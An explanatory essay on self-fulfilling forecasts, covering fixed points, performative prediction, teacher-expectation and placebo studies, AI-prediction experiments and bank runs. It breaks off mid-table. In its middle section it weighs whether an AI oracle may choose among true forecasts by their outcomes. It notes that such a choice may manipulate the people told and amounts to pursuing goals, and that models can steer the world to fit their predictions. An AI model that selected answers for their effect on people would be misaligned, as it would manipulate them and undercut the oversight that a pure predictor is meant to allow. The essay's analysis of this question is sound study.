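# When several forecasts would each come true: may an AI announce the one with the best outcome?

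## How a forecast can make itself true, and why several can

A self-fulfilling forecast is one that turns out accurate partly because somebody announced it. People who read a forecast about an election, a price, a bank or an examination may act differently because of it, and their actions can change the outcome. Economists argued about the problem in the 1920s, the sociologist Robert K. Merton named it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), and it has had its own literature in machine learning since 2020. Sometimes two or more different forecasts would each come true if announced, so the forecaster cannot choose between them on accuracy alone. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because some researchers hope to build powerful systems that only make forecasts.

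*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes a founder who asks an AI how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how much they invest and how hard everybody works. If the AI announces 0.9, people invest more and work harder, and the startup does have a 0.9 chance. If the AI announces 0.1, they invest and work less, and the chance is 0.1. An announcement of 0.8 would also come true, though only precariously. If the AI stays silent, the chance is 0.4.

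Both forecasts would be accurate in the usual sense for probabilities. Of many startups in this position, about nine in ten would succeed if told 0.9, and about one in ten would succeed if told 0.1. The founder would prefer the forecast of 0.9.

### The response function

If the AI announces the probability p, the actual probability of success becomes g(p), where g is called the response function. The announcement is still correct after everyone has reacted to it when g(p) = p, and such a p is called a fixed point of g. The baseline is the probability of success when nobody announces a forecast.

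For the startup, Heitzig's formula comes to

g(p) = p − (25/36)(3p + 1)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9).

When p is 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, one of the last three factors is zero, the whole subtracted term vanishes, and g(p) = p. Heitzig constructed the formula to have exactly these fixed points between 0 and 1, and nobody has measured anything like it on real investors. What it offers is a case in which one can calculate everything:

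| Announced probability | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual probability afterwards | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

A forecast of 0.4 is correct if nobody hears it, but once the investors do, the chance drops to 0.31 and the forecast is wrong. So the AI cannot avoid the difficulty by working out what would have happened if it had said nothing and publishing that.

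### Why at least one forecast comes true

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would always set off activity that invalidated it. The formal reply came in 1954, from Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani in a paper on prices and from Herbert Simon in a paper on elections (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect because the people concerned never learn of them, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can change the course of events and still come true. If g, the function that gives the outcome for each announced forecast, is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump, then g has at least one fixed point, which is a forecast that comes true when announced.

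Simon's argument for this can be drawn in a square, with the announced probability running from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the actual probability running from 0 to 1 up the side. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A line across the square shows the actual probability that follows each announcement. It cannot start below the diagonal on the left edge or end above it on the right edge, because the diagonal runs from the lowest possible point to the highest. If the line is unbroken, it must therefore touch the diagonal at least once, and each point where it does is a forecast that comes true.

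The argument allows the line to cross the diagonal more than once. The startup's line crosses it three times. It starts above the diagonal (0.05 after an announcement of 0), falls below it at 0.1, rises above it again at 0.8 and falls below it for good at 0.9. Any line that starts above the diagonal and ends below it must cross an odd number of times, not counting points where it only touches the diagonal.

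A fixed point may exist without the forecaster being able to find it, because finding it requires knowing g. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that people's reaction depends on how far they believe the forecaster, so each degree of credibility has a different response function with different fixed points. An AI that half the investors trust cannot simply use the forecasts that would come true if all of them trusted it.

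### Stable forecasts and thresholds

The three true forecasts in the startup example differ in how sensitive they are to a small error. Suppose the AI announces a figure, works out the outcome that the reaction to it would produce, announces that outcome as the new figure, and repeats this. Near a fixed point, each round multiplies the remaining error by roughly the slope of g at that point, which is how much the outcome changes per unit change in the announcement.

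At 0.1 the slope is about 0.49. An announcement of 0.12 leads to an actual probability of about 0.11, and the next correction halves the error again. At 0.9 the slope is about 0.79, so errors shrink by about a fifth per round, and both points are stable. At 0.8 the slope is about 1.17, so errors grow. An announcement of 0.78 leads to a probability of about 0.776, and one of 0.82 leads to about 0.823. The forecast of 0.8 comes true only if the AI announces exactly that figure. In practice 0.8 works as a threshold, because repeated corrections lead to 0.1 from starting figures below it and to 0.9 from those above it.

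The baseline of 0.4 is well below that threshold. A forecaster who starts from the founder's chance without a forecast and keeps correcting for the reaction announces 0.40, 0.31, 0.23, 0.17 and so on, down towards 0.1. Each correction is reasonable, but of the forecasts that would come true, 0.1 has the worst outcome. It leaves the founder with a quarter of the chance she would have had if she had never asked.

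### Forecasts that change nothing, defeat themselves or fulfil themselves

Many forecasts have no effect on what they describe. Merton's example is the return of Halley's comet, whose orbit is the same whatever astronomers publish. The response function is then a flat line at the baseline and crosses the diagonal once. The forecast at the crossing is accurate but not self-fulfilling, because it would have been just as accurate unpublished. Whether a forecast has an effect depends on whether anyone can act on it, even in the natural world, where Merton thought forecasts generally had none. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, imagines a physicist who correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in a hundred days, given existing technology. An engineer reads the forecast and invents a way to stop the asteroid, so the forecast fails.

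The asteroid forecast defeats itself, as does a standard example that Harel takes from the philosopher Roger Buck. An economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. The growers believe it and switch their land to other crops, so the glut never comes, and the price may even rise a little. Traffic forecasts can also defeat themselves, when drivers crowd onto a road because they heard it was clear. In all such cases g slopes downwards, meaning that the more of something people expect, the less of it they get. A continuous line that slopes downwards crosses the diagonal exactly once, so exactly one forecast would be right. In the wheat example, it could be a price drop small enough that the growers, on hearing the forecast, cut back just enough to produce that price.

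Harel objects that continuity often fails in practice. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share of the vote can take only eleven values, pollsters round their figures, and shoppers treat $40 as a very different price from $39.99. The objection is serious for self-defeating forecasts, because a downward jump can carry the line across the diagonal without touching it, and then no public forecast is correct. It is much weaker for the startup example. If an investor pays only when the forecast reaches 0.5, the line jumps upwards at that point, but a response function that never falls as the announcement rises has a fixed point even if it jumps. (This follows from a theorem of Knaster and Tarski, which Heitzig uses in a more elaborate way.) Harel thinks self-fulfilling reactions pose no special problem for prediction, since they can only help a forecast come true. That seems right about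 whether a correct forecast exists, but it doesn't tell a forecaster with three correct forecasts which one to announce.

Self-fulfilling forecasts need an upward slope, meaning that people do more of something when they expect more of it. Palacio-Vera's model separates "trackers", who act as they expect most others to act, like depositors in a bank run, from "hermits", who do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a jam. In his model, when everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even if a correct private one is not, because nothing settles what people will do until somebody makes an announcement.

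Several true forecasts require more than an upward slope. If the slope of g stays below 1 everywhere, the outcome minus the announcement keeps falling as the announcement rises, so it can equal zero only once. Two stable fixed points therefore require a stretch between them where people over-respond, so that an extra point of forecast produces more than an extra point of outcome. This happens in the startup example, where raising the announcement from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the actual probability by about 0.125. Whether real audiences ever react that strongly is an empirical question. If their reactions are weaker, there is only one true forecast and the AI has no choice to make between them.

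### Merton's definition and the fixed-point definition

Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy is narrower than a fixed point, because it starts from "a false definition of the situation", which prompts behaviour that makes it true. His example is an invented bank, the Last National Bank, which is sound in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency spreads among its depositors. They queue to withdraw their savings, the queues frighten more depositors, and within two days the bank has failed. Merton adds that the prophet will then point to the outcome as proof of having been right from the start, and he calls the result a "reign of error". In a footnote he names the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", and sets it aside.

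The startup forecasts do not fit this description well. An AI that announces 0.9, knowing how the investors will react, never believes anything false. Its forecast is about what will happen given the announcement, and it is correct from the moment the AI speaks. Before anyone hears the forecast, the chance is 0.4, so 0.9 is false as a description of the startup at that point, but so are 0.1 and 0.8.

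Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, runs into a similar difficulty. When police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, we can say that the crowd would have gone home if the police had shown restraint, but it makes little sense to ask whether it was "really" violent beforehand. Biggs therefore amends the definition to cover beliefs that are false or arbitrary, where arbitrary means that a different belief would have created a different reality. That description fits the startup exactly. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misread the causation and think the belief merely reflected the facts. Driving on the left in Britain does not qualify, because every driver knows that the only reason to do it is that the others do. The fixed-point definition has no such requirement, so a forecast can satisfy g(p) = p whether or not the audience understands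 that its own reaction makes the number true.

Under a third definition, from Kopec's *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (2011), a forecast is weakly self-fulfilling if announcing it raises the probability of the predicted event, even if the outcome still depends partly on chance. In Kopec's example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin, so Smith is more than 99.9% likely to win. If an analyst predicts on television that Jones will win, eighteen people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones, who is then more than 99.9% likely to win. This definition captures influence well, but an influential forecast can still be inaccurate. Announcing 0.5 raises the startup's chance from 0.40 to 0.42, so the forecast is weakly self-fulfilling but still wrong by 0.08. The forecasts discussed below have to be accurate as well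 as influential.

### Prediction by machine

In machine learning this subject is called performative prediction, after a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues. Machine learning ordinarily assumes that the data come from a fixed source which the model does not disturb. In performative prediction, a model's predictions change the behaviour of the people who use it, and so change the data on which engineers later test and retrain it. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that its own use produces. Such a model is the counterpart of a fixed point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this stability to an echo chamber, because retraining on those data gives no reason to change the model, even where a quite different model would have a lower error on the data it would itself produce.

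Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, γ how sharply the model's error curves upwards around its minimum, and β how strongly a shift in the data affects the best choice of model. Like the earlier condition, this requires that people not react too strongly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a model can reduce its error by learning, which means fitting the world as it is, or by steering, which means moving the world to a state that is easier to fit.

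Predictive models already have such effects in ordinary use. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on the subject and describes such models as increasingly common in high-stakes decisions. For example, a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the extra cost causes the default. A hospital's model gives a patient a high probability of dying, the doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. A model that flags patients likely to return to hospital has the opposite effect, because the warning leads to follow-up care that keeps them at home. In the lending and mortality cases, later records make the model look accurate, which is the same problem Merton saw with the prophet.

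These are narrow systems with one task each. A more ambitious kind of predictive AI would answer questions about what is or will be the case, possibly far better than any human forecaster, and pursue no goals of its own. Researchers also call such systems oracles, and Yoshua Bengio and colleagues are developing a version called "Scientist AI". Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that act in the world to achieve their goals and might resist or deceive people who get in the way. Proponents hope that a system that only reports what it believes would be safer because it would have no reason to do this.

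Heitzig grants that the idea is appealing but points to a gap in it. People consult an oracle in order to act on its answer, so the answer's influence on events is part of the service. But when several answers would each come true, a selection rule has to determine which one the oracle gives. That rule might be an accident of training, a convention the designers fixed in advance, or a preference about outcomes.

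One appealing rule, the benign choice, is for the AI to announce whichever true forecast has the best outcome, which for the startup is 0.9. There are three views on whether this is acceptable. The first is that it is truthful help, because the forecast is accurate, every other accurate forecast would leave the founder worse off, and doctors and teachers often do good with well-placed confidence. The second is that it manipulates the investors, who take the number for a report on the startup when the AI picked it for its effect on them. The third is that an AI that selects its answers by their consequences is already pursuing an outcome, even if a kind one, so the argument that it is safe because it only predicts no longer applies.

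## How expectations change what one person does or feels

The usual evidence that a hopeful forecast can help the person it is about comes from teaching and medicine. A pupil whose teacher expects them to do well may learn more, and a patient who expects relief may feel less pain. An AI could do someone a lot of good by choosing what to predict if these effects are large, but if they are small, announcing a high figure will mostly just make the forecast wrong.

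Most of the studies below report results in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations would lift a pupil from the middle of a large group to above about 58% of it.

### Pupils whom teachers expect to bloom

Rosenthal and Jacobson's *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968) describes the best-known experiment, which took place at an American elementary school in 1965. They gave the children an ordinary IQ test but told the teachers it was a new test for spotting pupils about to make an intellectual spurt. They then named about a fifth of the children as likely "spurters". They had picked the names at random, so any later difference between these children and the rest had to come from the label or from chance.

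When they tested everyone again, the labelled children had gained 12.2 IQ points on average and the others 8.4. Chance alone would produce an advantage that large about twice in a hundred experiments. The advantage was very uneven across the school:

| Grade | Labelled children | Their average gain | Average gain of the others | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 27.4 | 12.0 | 15.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 16.5 | 7.0 | 9.5 |
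| 3 | 14 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 12 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 9 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 11 | 10.0 | 10.7 | −0.7 |

Nearly all of the effect comes from nineteen children in the two youngest grades, and critics soon asked whether the test had measured those children properly. Raudenbush (1984), in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*, sets out the objections. A young child's score on a written test depends heavily on whether the child is willing to attempt the questions, and the youngest pupils' first scores were oddly low and erratic. The teachers also gave the final test themselves, so they could have coached the children they believed in. In the original results, even unlabelled first and second graders gained 27 points on the reasoning part of the test, far too much for one year's growth. An outside administrator who did not know which children were on the list retested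 three classes and got similar results, which counts against coaching but does not resolve the doubts about the first scores.

Rosenthal and Judy Evans repeated the experiment in two middle-class schools in the Midwest and found no advantage in total IQ for the labelled children. In reasoning, labelled boys gained more than other boys and labelled girls gained less than other girls, whereas in the original school the girls had benefited. Rosenthal and Jacobson reported this in a long footnote and admitted they could not explain it.

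Raudenbush then pooled 18 experiments of this kind and found an average effect on IQ of 0.11 standard deviations, or less than two points on a typical scale. The effect was larger when teachers had spent less time with the children before hearing the false information. It was 0.32, or about five IQ points, when they had never taught the children, 0.26 after one week of contact, 0.08 after two weeks and −0.04 after more than two weeks. Among the experiments with little prior contact, the effect also appeared when the testers did not know which children had been labelled, so coaching is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

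The obvious explanation is that teachers who already know a child have their own evidence and mostly do not believe a researcher's list. In one experiment that began months into the school year, 61% of the teachers said afterwards that they had not expected the named children to improve. Raudenbush cautions that the researchers who reached teachers early also tended to work harder at being believed. In one case the principal met teachers individually to stress the importance of the falsified scores. Some of the apparent effect of timing may be an effect of persuasion. Either way, the experiments worked when the teachers believed the forecast.

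Outside experiments, it is harder to tell whether an expectation causes an outcome or merely predicts it. Jussim and Harber conclude in *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies* (2005) that teachers' expectations may predict pupils' results more because they are accurate than because they fulfil themselves. *The Role of Teachers' Expectations* (2012) puts the usual effect at a correlation of 0.10 to 0.20, which would account for 1% to 4% of the variance in pupils' results.

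*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (Hill and Jones, 2021) separates the two explanations using records from North Carolina, where teachers rated every pupil's mastery of a subject on a four-level scale. Some teachers consistently rate pupils higher than their results justify. Hill and Jones measured this optimism from a teacher's pupils in other years, then compared how the same child did under more and less optimistic teachers. A rating one level higher raised the child's score on the state test by about 0.07 standard deviations. As a check, they tested whether a future teacher's expectations affected the child's current score and found no effect. The gains generally disappeared in later years. If optimistic teachers are also better teachers in some way not recorded in the data, the true effect is smaller than 0.07.

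Programmes that try to raise teachers' expectations have shown larger effects. *The effects of teacher expectation interventions on teachers' expectations and student achievement* (de Boer, Timmermans and van der Werf, 2018) found that, across 19 such programmes, expectations rose by an average of 0.38 standard deviations and achievement by 0.30. But some of these programmes worked by changing how teachers behave in class, which could help pupils regardless of expectations.

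In the original experiment, the researchers gave the forecast to the teachers and not to the children, so it could affect the children only through the teachers' conduct. Hill and Jones list the channels that Rosenthal later proposed: a warmer climate, more feedback on the work itself, harder material and more chances to answer. Of these, warmth and harder material have the strongest links to both expectations and achievement. The startup founder's forecast also works partly in this way, since it affects her prospects through what investors do for her.

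### Telling the pupil

A forecast can also go straight to the person it concerns. Asim, Jain and Khandelwal tested this in *Great Expectations?* with 1,537 pupils at 15 private schools in Pakistan. They asked mathematics teachers to give two marks for each pupil, the lowest they expected the pupil to get and a more ambitious one they thought the pupil could achieve. Pupils in some classes then received one of the two marks, chosen at random, in an email sent in the teacher's name. Pupils in other classes received only a reminder of their last mark, and a control group received nothing. The teachers did not know which pupils had received which message, so they could not treat them differently because of it.

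Pupils who received an expectation scored 0.21 standard deviations higher in mathematics than the control group, or about three percentage points. The ambitious mark produced a gain of 0.27, and the lower mark produced 0.13, too little to distinguish from chance. The plain reminder, which contained no forecast, produced a gain of 0.18. About a third of pupils interpreted the reminder as encouragement from the teacher, so part of the apparent effect of an expectation may come from receiving a personal message.

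At the second round of examinations, however, pupils who had received a mathematics expectation did 0.45 standard deviations worse in English than the control group, although the two rounds together showed no reliable loss. Asim and colleagues suggest that the pupils may have moved effort from one subject to the other. A forecaster who picks the announcement with the best outcome in mathematics could miss a possible loss in English. After 12 and 18 months the average gain in mathematics had disappeared, though pupils whose teachers had set them a mark well above their earlier results still did better.

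Asim and colleagues say that by "expectation" they mean a desired result, not a statistical prediction, but we can still compare the marks with the pupils' results. On average, pupils who received the lower mark came close to meeting it. Those who received the ambitious mark fell about 6 percentage points short, against 9 points for pupils who received only the reminder, though the trial was too small to show that this difference was real. The message that helped most would therefore have been wrong as a forecast, and an AI that may announce only what will come true could not have sent it.

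The trial also gives a rough estimate of the slope of the response function. When the announced mark was 10 percentage points further above a pupil's earlier score, the benefit rose by 2 points, or by nearly 3 after adjusting for the earlier score. That is a slope of 0.2 to 0.3, far below the slope above 1 that two stable true forecasts require. With a slope of 0.2, adding 10 points to the one true forecast would raise the pupil's mark by 2 points and leave the forecast 8 points too high.

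### Placebos, nocebos and the wording of risks

A placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient, such as a sugar pill, and the placebo effect is the improvement that comes from receiving it. A nocebo effect is an unpleasant effect that comes from expecting one. For example, a patient who has heard that a tablet causes headaches may get a headache after taking an inert copy.

Psychologists usually explain both through two processes. One is expectation. The doctor says the pill will ease the pain, the patient believes it, and the pain eases. The other is conditioning, or learning by repetition. After someone has taken an effective painkiller many times, seeing and swallowing the pill can bring some relief even without a conscious expectation. A forecast can create an expectation but not years of experience with pills that worked, so a forecaster who has only words should not count on the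 whole of a measured placebo effect.

The measured placebo effect is smaller than its reputation suggests. Pain often eases without treatment, and people tend to join trials when their symptoms are at their worst, so many patients in a placebo group would have improved anyway. *Placebos in clinical care* (2021) traces the reputation partly to Henry Beecher's 1955 review "The powerful placebo", which counted all improvement in the placebo group as an effect of the placebo. *A meta-analysis of pain intensity changes after placebo interventions in facial pain* (2026) found that pain fell by about 30% in the placebo groups of 71 randomised trials, but that figure also includes improvement that would have happened without the placebo.

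Researchers isolate the effect by comparing patients who get a placebo with patients who get nothing. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, made this comparison for a wide range of conditions in 2010. According to *Contextual effects* (2024), placebos reduced pain by 0.28 standard deviations across 60 trials with 4,154 participants. That is about 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, too little for the average patient to notice. In six trials that recorded only whether patients had pain, the placebo made no detectable difference.

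Belief also seems to affect only some outcomes. Earlier analyses by Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and Peter Gøtzsche found a placebo effect only on symptoms that patients report themselves, above all pain. *Evidence for placebo effects on physical but not on biochemical outcome parameters* (2007) found effects on physical measurements too, but none on biochemical ones. An AI that chose a cheerful prognosis might therefore change how ill a patient feels without changing the result of a blood test.

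Even the effect on feelings is uncertain, because a patient who knows that the doctor expects improvement may politely report some. *Acupuncture for the Treatment of Pain* (2019) quotes the Cochrane reviewers' own conclusion that it is difficult to tell a real change in symptoms from biased reporting. The same reviewers found that the effect on pain ranged from negligible to clinically important, and that differences in how doctors informed patients explained part of the range. This last finding is the most encouraging one here for a forecaster, since information is all that a forecaster can provide. (All of this concerns ordinary placebos, which patients do not know to be inert. Openly disclosed ones bear mainly on whether a benign choice has to deceive anyone.)

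Side-effect warnings are closer to the case of an AI choosing among true statements, because doctors have to give them. *Minimizing Drug Adverse Events by Informing About the Nocebo Effect* (2019) points out that in clinical trials, people on placebos report many of the same side effects as people on the drug, which suggests that the warnings cause some of the reports. If so, a published side-effect rate is already something like a fixed point, because it comes from patients who had heard the warning and describes other patients who will hear it too. A patient who never heard the warning might have a lower risk.

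A doctor who must give the true rate of a side effect can still choose how to word it. "30% of patients will get a headache" and "70% of patients will not get a headache" report the same fact. *Can Positive Framing Reduce Nocebo Side Effects?* (2019) reviewed six studies of such choices, and five found that positive framing had some effect. This is a lenient test, because a study counted toward the five if the framing changed any one of several outcomes, including how threatening the side effect seemed and whether people blamed the medicine for a symptom.

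*Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (Kube, Kelley and colleagues, 2026) later tested the two halves of the process in separate experiments. First, 244 people imagined taking four medicines and estimated their own risk of a side effect. For three of the four, people gave higher estimates after reading the chance that the side effect would occur than after reading the equivalent chance that it would not. They also gave higher estimates for "1 in 100" than for "1%".

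The researchers then tested real sensations. They rubbed an inert cream on the arms of 179 volunteers, told them it contained a local anaesthetic, and described the risk of itching in one of four ways. Only 11% reported any itch, and the wording made no significant difference. In a final experiment with 110 people, they raised the stated risk. This time 17% reported itching, but people who had heard nothing about itching reported it just as often. For this symptom, wording that had shifted expectations in the imagined cases had no visible effect on what people felt. The wording may still matter for symptoms that are easier to provoke, because an experiment that fails to produce a nocebo effect can't show whether framing would have reduced it.

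### Predictions by an AI

People might ignore what an AI predicts about them, because it lacks the authority a teacher has over a pupil or a doctor has over a patient. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested whether they do in four online studies with 1,305 participants. The studies adapted Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in decision theory. The participant sees two boxes and can take both or only Box B. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI has predicted that the participant will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that the participant will take both. The participant does not know the prediction, and the contents are already fixed.

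Taking both boxes pays a dollar more than taking Box B alone, whatever Box B contains. But a participant who thinks that the AI can foresee the choice may reason that it will have filled Box B only for people who take that box alone. On that reasoning, it can make sense to give up the sure dollar.

In the first study, with 200 people, 41% gave up the dollar and took only Box B when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, with 601 people, the figures were 45% for the AI and 15% for a random generator. Chatting beforehand with a chatbot that posed as a psychological profiler made no real difference (42%). Across both studies, mentioning an AI multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

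About 43% of the people facing an AI took only Box B, which lowered their earnings. If the AI always predicted that choice, they would each receive $3 instead of $4, and average earnings would be 10.7% lower than if everyone took both boxes. If it always predicted that people would take both, those who took only Box B would receive nothing instead of $1, and average earnings would be 42.9% lower.

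The third study gave 303 people everyday stories with the same structure. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer the participant a job, based on a prediction of whether the participant will attend interviews elsewhere. The participant then chooses whether to turn down another interview. Across the stories, people gave up the extra option 10.6% of the time when there was no prediction, 26.7% when an AI had made one and 36.6% when a human expert had. So the effect is not specific to AI, and people gave somewhat more weight to the human expert's prediction. The choices were hypothetical, with no money at stake.

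It is less clear why people behaved this way. In the second study, they guessed that the AI would be right about 62% of the time, although nobody had told them anything about its accuracy. At 62% accuracy, even someone who treats their choice as evidence of the prediction should expect more money from taking both boxes. Both boxes are worth $1 + 0.38 × $3 = $2.14 on average, while Box B alone is worth 0.62 × $3 = $1.86. Leaving the dollar pays only if accuracy exceeds two thirds. People who left the dollar and people who took it also had similar opinions of the AI's accuracy. Naito and Shirado infer that people differ in how far they treat their own choice as a sign of what the AI predicted. Some participants seem just to have been confused. A few explained that they took only Box B to do the opposite of what the AI would predict, but under the rules this would have left them with an empty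 box.

The fourth study comes closest to a self-fulfilling forecast. For five rounds, 201 people faced the same choice and learned after each round what the AI had predicted. It always predicted Box B alone for half of them and both boxes for the other half. The overall accuracy of these predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people adapted to them. All of the improvement came from the group for whom the AI predicted both boxes, where the share taking only Box B fell to 30.6% by the last round. In the other group, that share stayed roughly level and was about 49% in the last round, as calculated from the overall accuracy.

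Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, which is fair in that an arbitrary prediction became more accurate because of how people reacted to it. But there is a plainer explanation for much of it. When the AI always predicted both boxes, Box B was always empty, so anyone who took it alone earned nothing that round, and people may have learned to stop doing so. The other group is harder to explain this way, because about half still took only Box B, even though it was always full and taking both would have earned them an extra dollar every time. The two groups received opposite predictions in every round, yet their behaviour at the end differed by only about 18 percentage points.

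The studies have two larger gaps as evidence on whether an AI may choose a forecast for people's benefit. First, no algorithm analysed the participants to make real predictions, so the results concern people's faith in AI and not what an accurate forecaster could do with that faith. Second, no one chose the predictions for the participants' good. In the first three studies, participants did not know what the AI had predicted when they made their choices, and reacting only to their belief that it had made a prediction cost them money.

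### When one person has two true forecasts

A benign choice works on one person only if the forecast changes what somebody believes and that belief changes the outcome. If b(p) is the belief that follows an announcement of p, and h(b) is the chance of the outcome given that belief, then the response function is g(p) = h(b(p)). Its slope is the slope of b multiplied by the slope of h, so it is close to zero if either of those is. The forecast did not change the beliefs of teachers who already knew their pupils. With the itching cream, the belief seems not to have changed the outcome.

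For two forecasts to come true, the product of the slopes of b and h has to exceed 1 over some range. Someone who trusts the forecaster completely adopts the announced figure, so b has a slope of 1 and h must have a slope above 1. None of the averages above comes near this. An effect of 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations is worth having, especially from a message that costs almost nothing, but with an effect that small, only one forecast would come true for the typical pupil or patient, so the AI has no choice to make.

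Averages can hide sharp individual responses, though, most likely when people are deciding whether to try. Imagine a student who will pass an entrance examination with probability 0.7 if she studies and 0.1 if she does not, and who will study only if she thinks her chance is at least 0.5. If she believes the AI, a forecast of 0.7 leads her to study and a forecast of 0.1 leads her not to, so either forecast would come true. Announcing the higher one raises her chance of passing by 60 percentage points, with no investors or teachers involved. If only a few pupils in a hundred are like her, the average effect in a trial would still be small.

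No study described here identifies such people. Asim and colleagues found the largest effect, about 0.5 standard deviations, among the pupils who were likely to do worst without help, a group that might be expected to include students about to give up. But that is an average over a group, and it does not show that any one pupil had two true forecasts. To use the benign choice on the student, an AI would have to know roughly where her threshold lies and what her chances are on either side of it. She would also have to trust the AI, and she has less reason to do so if she already has good evidence about her own ability. Steep responses are more likely when many people react to the same forecast, because each person's reaction gives the others a reason to react as well.

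## How an announced forecast settles what a group does

In a bank run, each depositor's best action depends on what the others do. A depositor who expects the others to leave their money in the bank should do the same, and one who expects them to withdraw should try to withdraw first. A public forecast can change what such a group does without changing anyone's effort, confidence or symptoms. Each depositor learns from it what the others will probably do and, because it is public, knows that they have heard it too.

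### A bank with ten depositors

The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of a bank run in 1983. *Do Sunspots Matter?* (Arifovic and Jiang, 2014) uses a simplified version that is easy to work through with small numbers.

Suppose ten people each have $100 in a bank, and the bank has put the $1,000 into an investment that will double in value if left alone. Anyone may withdraw early and receive $150, as long as the money lasts. If too many people withdraw for the bank to pay each of them $150, they split the $1,000 equally and anyone who waited gets nothing. Otherwise the money that remains doubles, and those who waited share it. Everyone decides at the same time. One depositor's payoff then depends on how many of the other nine withdraw:

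| Others who withdraw | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from waiting | $200 | $175 | $157 | $133 | $100 | $50 | $0 | $0 |
| Payoff from withdrawing | $150 | $150 | $150 | $150 | $150 | $143 | $125 | $100 |

A depositor gets more by waiting if at most three of the others withdraw, and more by withdrawing if four or more do. When nobody withdraws, each depositor gets $200, and one who withdrew alone would get only $150. When everybody withdraws, each gets back only their $100, and one who waited alone would get nothing. So "nobody will withdraw" and "everybody will withdraw" would each come true if the depositors believed it, even though the bank's investment is equally good in both cases.

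A depositor who acts on either forecast is behaving rationally. She may know that the bank is sound, and even that the forecast is the only reason for the run, but if she expects the other nine to withdraw, waiting will cost her $100. She doesn't need to be certain about what they will do. If she thinks the others will either all wait or all withdraw, waiting is the better bet when she puts the chance that they wait above two thirds. (If that chance is q, waiting is worth 200q on average and withdrawing is worth 150q + 100(1 − q), which are equal at q = 2/3.) A forecast has to bring enough depositors' estimates of that chance above two thirds to produce calm, or below it to produce a run.

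The depositors also show the steep response that was missing from the studies of single pupils and patients. If they believe a forecast of three withdrawals, each expects two or three others to withdraw, so all ten wait. If they believe a forecast of five, all ten withdraw. Raising the forecast by two therefore adds ten withdrawals, although each depositor is only comparing two sums of money. Both forecasts are wrong, and choosing a number between them wouldn't correct the error. Only forecasts of 0 and 10 come true, apart from the case of an unstable balance in which every depositor withdraws with the same intermediate probability.

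A private forecast would have much less effect, because a depositor who alone hears that the bank will stay calm has no reason to think that the other depositors expect the same. *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?* supports this with an experiment on inflation forecasts. People gave the central bank's projections significantly less credence when they were forecasting on their own and didn't need to think about what others would do. The paper concludes that projections work primarily by coordinating people.

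The effect of an announcement is hard to isolate outside the laboratory, since officials usually speak when something is already wrong. Arifovic and Jiang mention two cases. In June 2008 Senator Charles Schumer released a letter questioning whether the American bank IndyMac was viable, and some people blamed the letter for the panic among the bank's depositors. During the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Federal Reserve announced that its payment system was "fully operational", and commentators credited the message with helping to maintain confidence. In both cases, the same thing might have happened without the announcement.

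### Groups that followed a random forecast

Experimenters can avoid this problem by making the forecasts uninformative. Economists call a public signal that has no bearing on the underlying facts a "sunspot", after a nineteenth-century theory that linked business cycles to the solar cycle. If people still follow such a signal, it can only be because they expect one another to.

Arifovic and Jiang put groups of ten people in the position of the depositors above, for 50 rounds with real money at stake. Before each round, everyone saw a forecast that withdrawals would be above or below the number at which withdrawing starts to pay. The researchers told participants in the instructions that a computer had generated the forecasts at random and that the experimenter knew no better than they did how many people would withdraw. In six practice rounds beforehand, the researchers set the number of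 withdrawals so that the forecasts came true.

Six groups played each of three versions of the game, which differed in how many depositors had to wait before waiting paid more than withdrawing. In theory, both forecasts could fulfil themselves in all three versions. In practice, the groups followed them in only one:

| Share of depositors who must wait | Average withdrawals after a "low" forecast | Average withdrawals after a "high" forecast |
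|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.21 | 0.26 |
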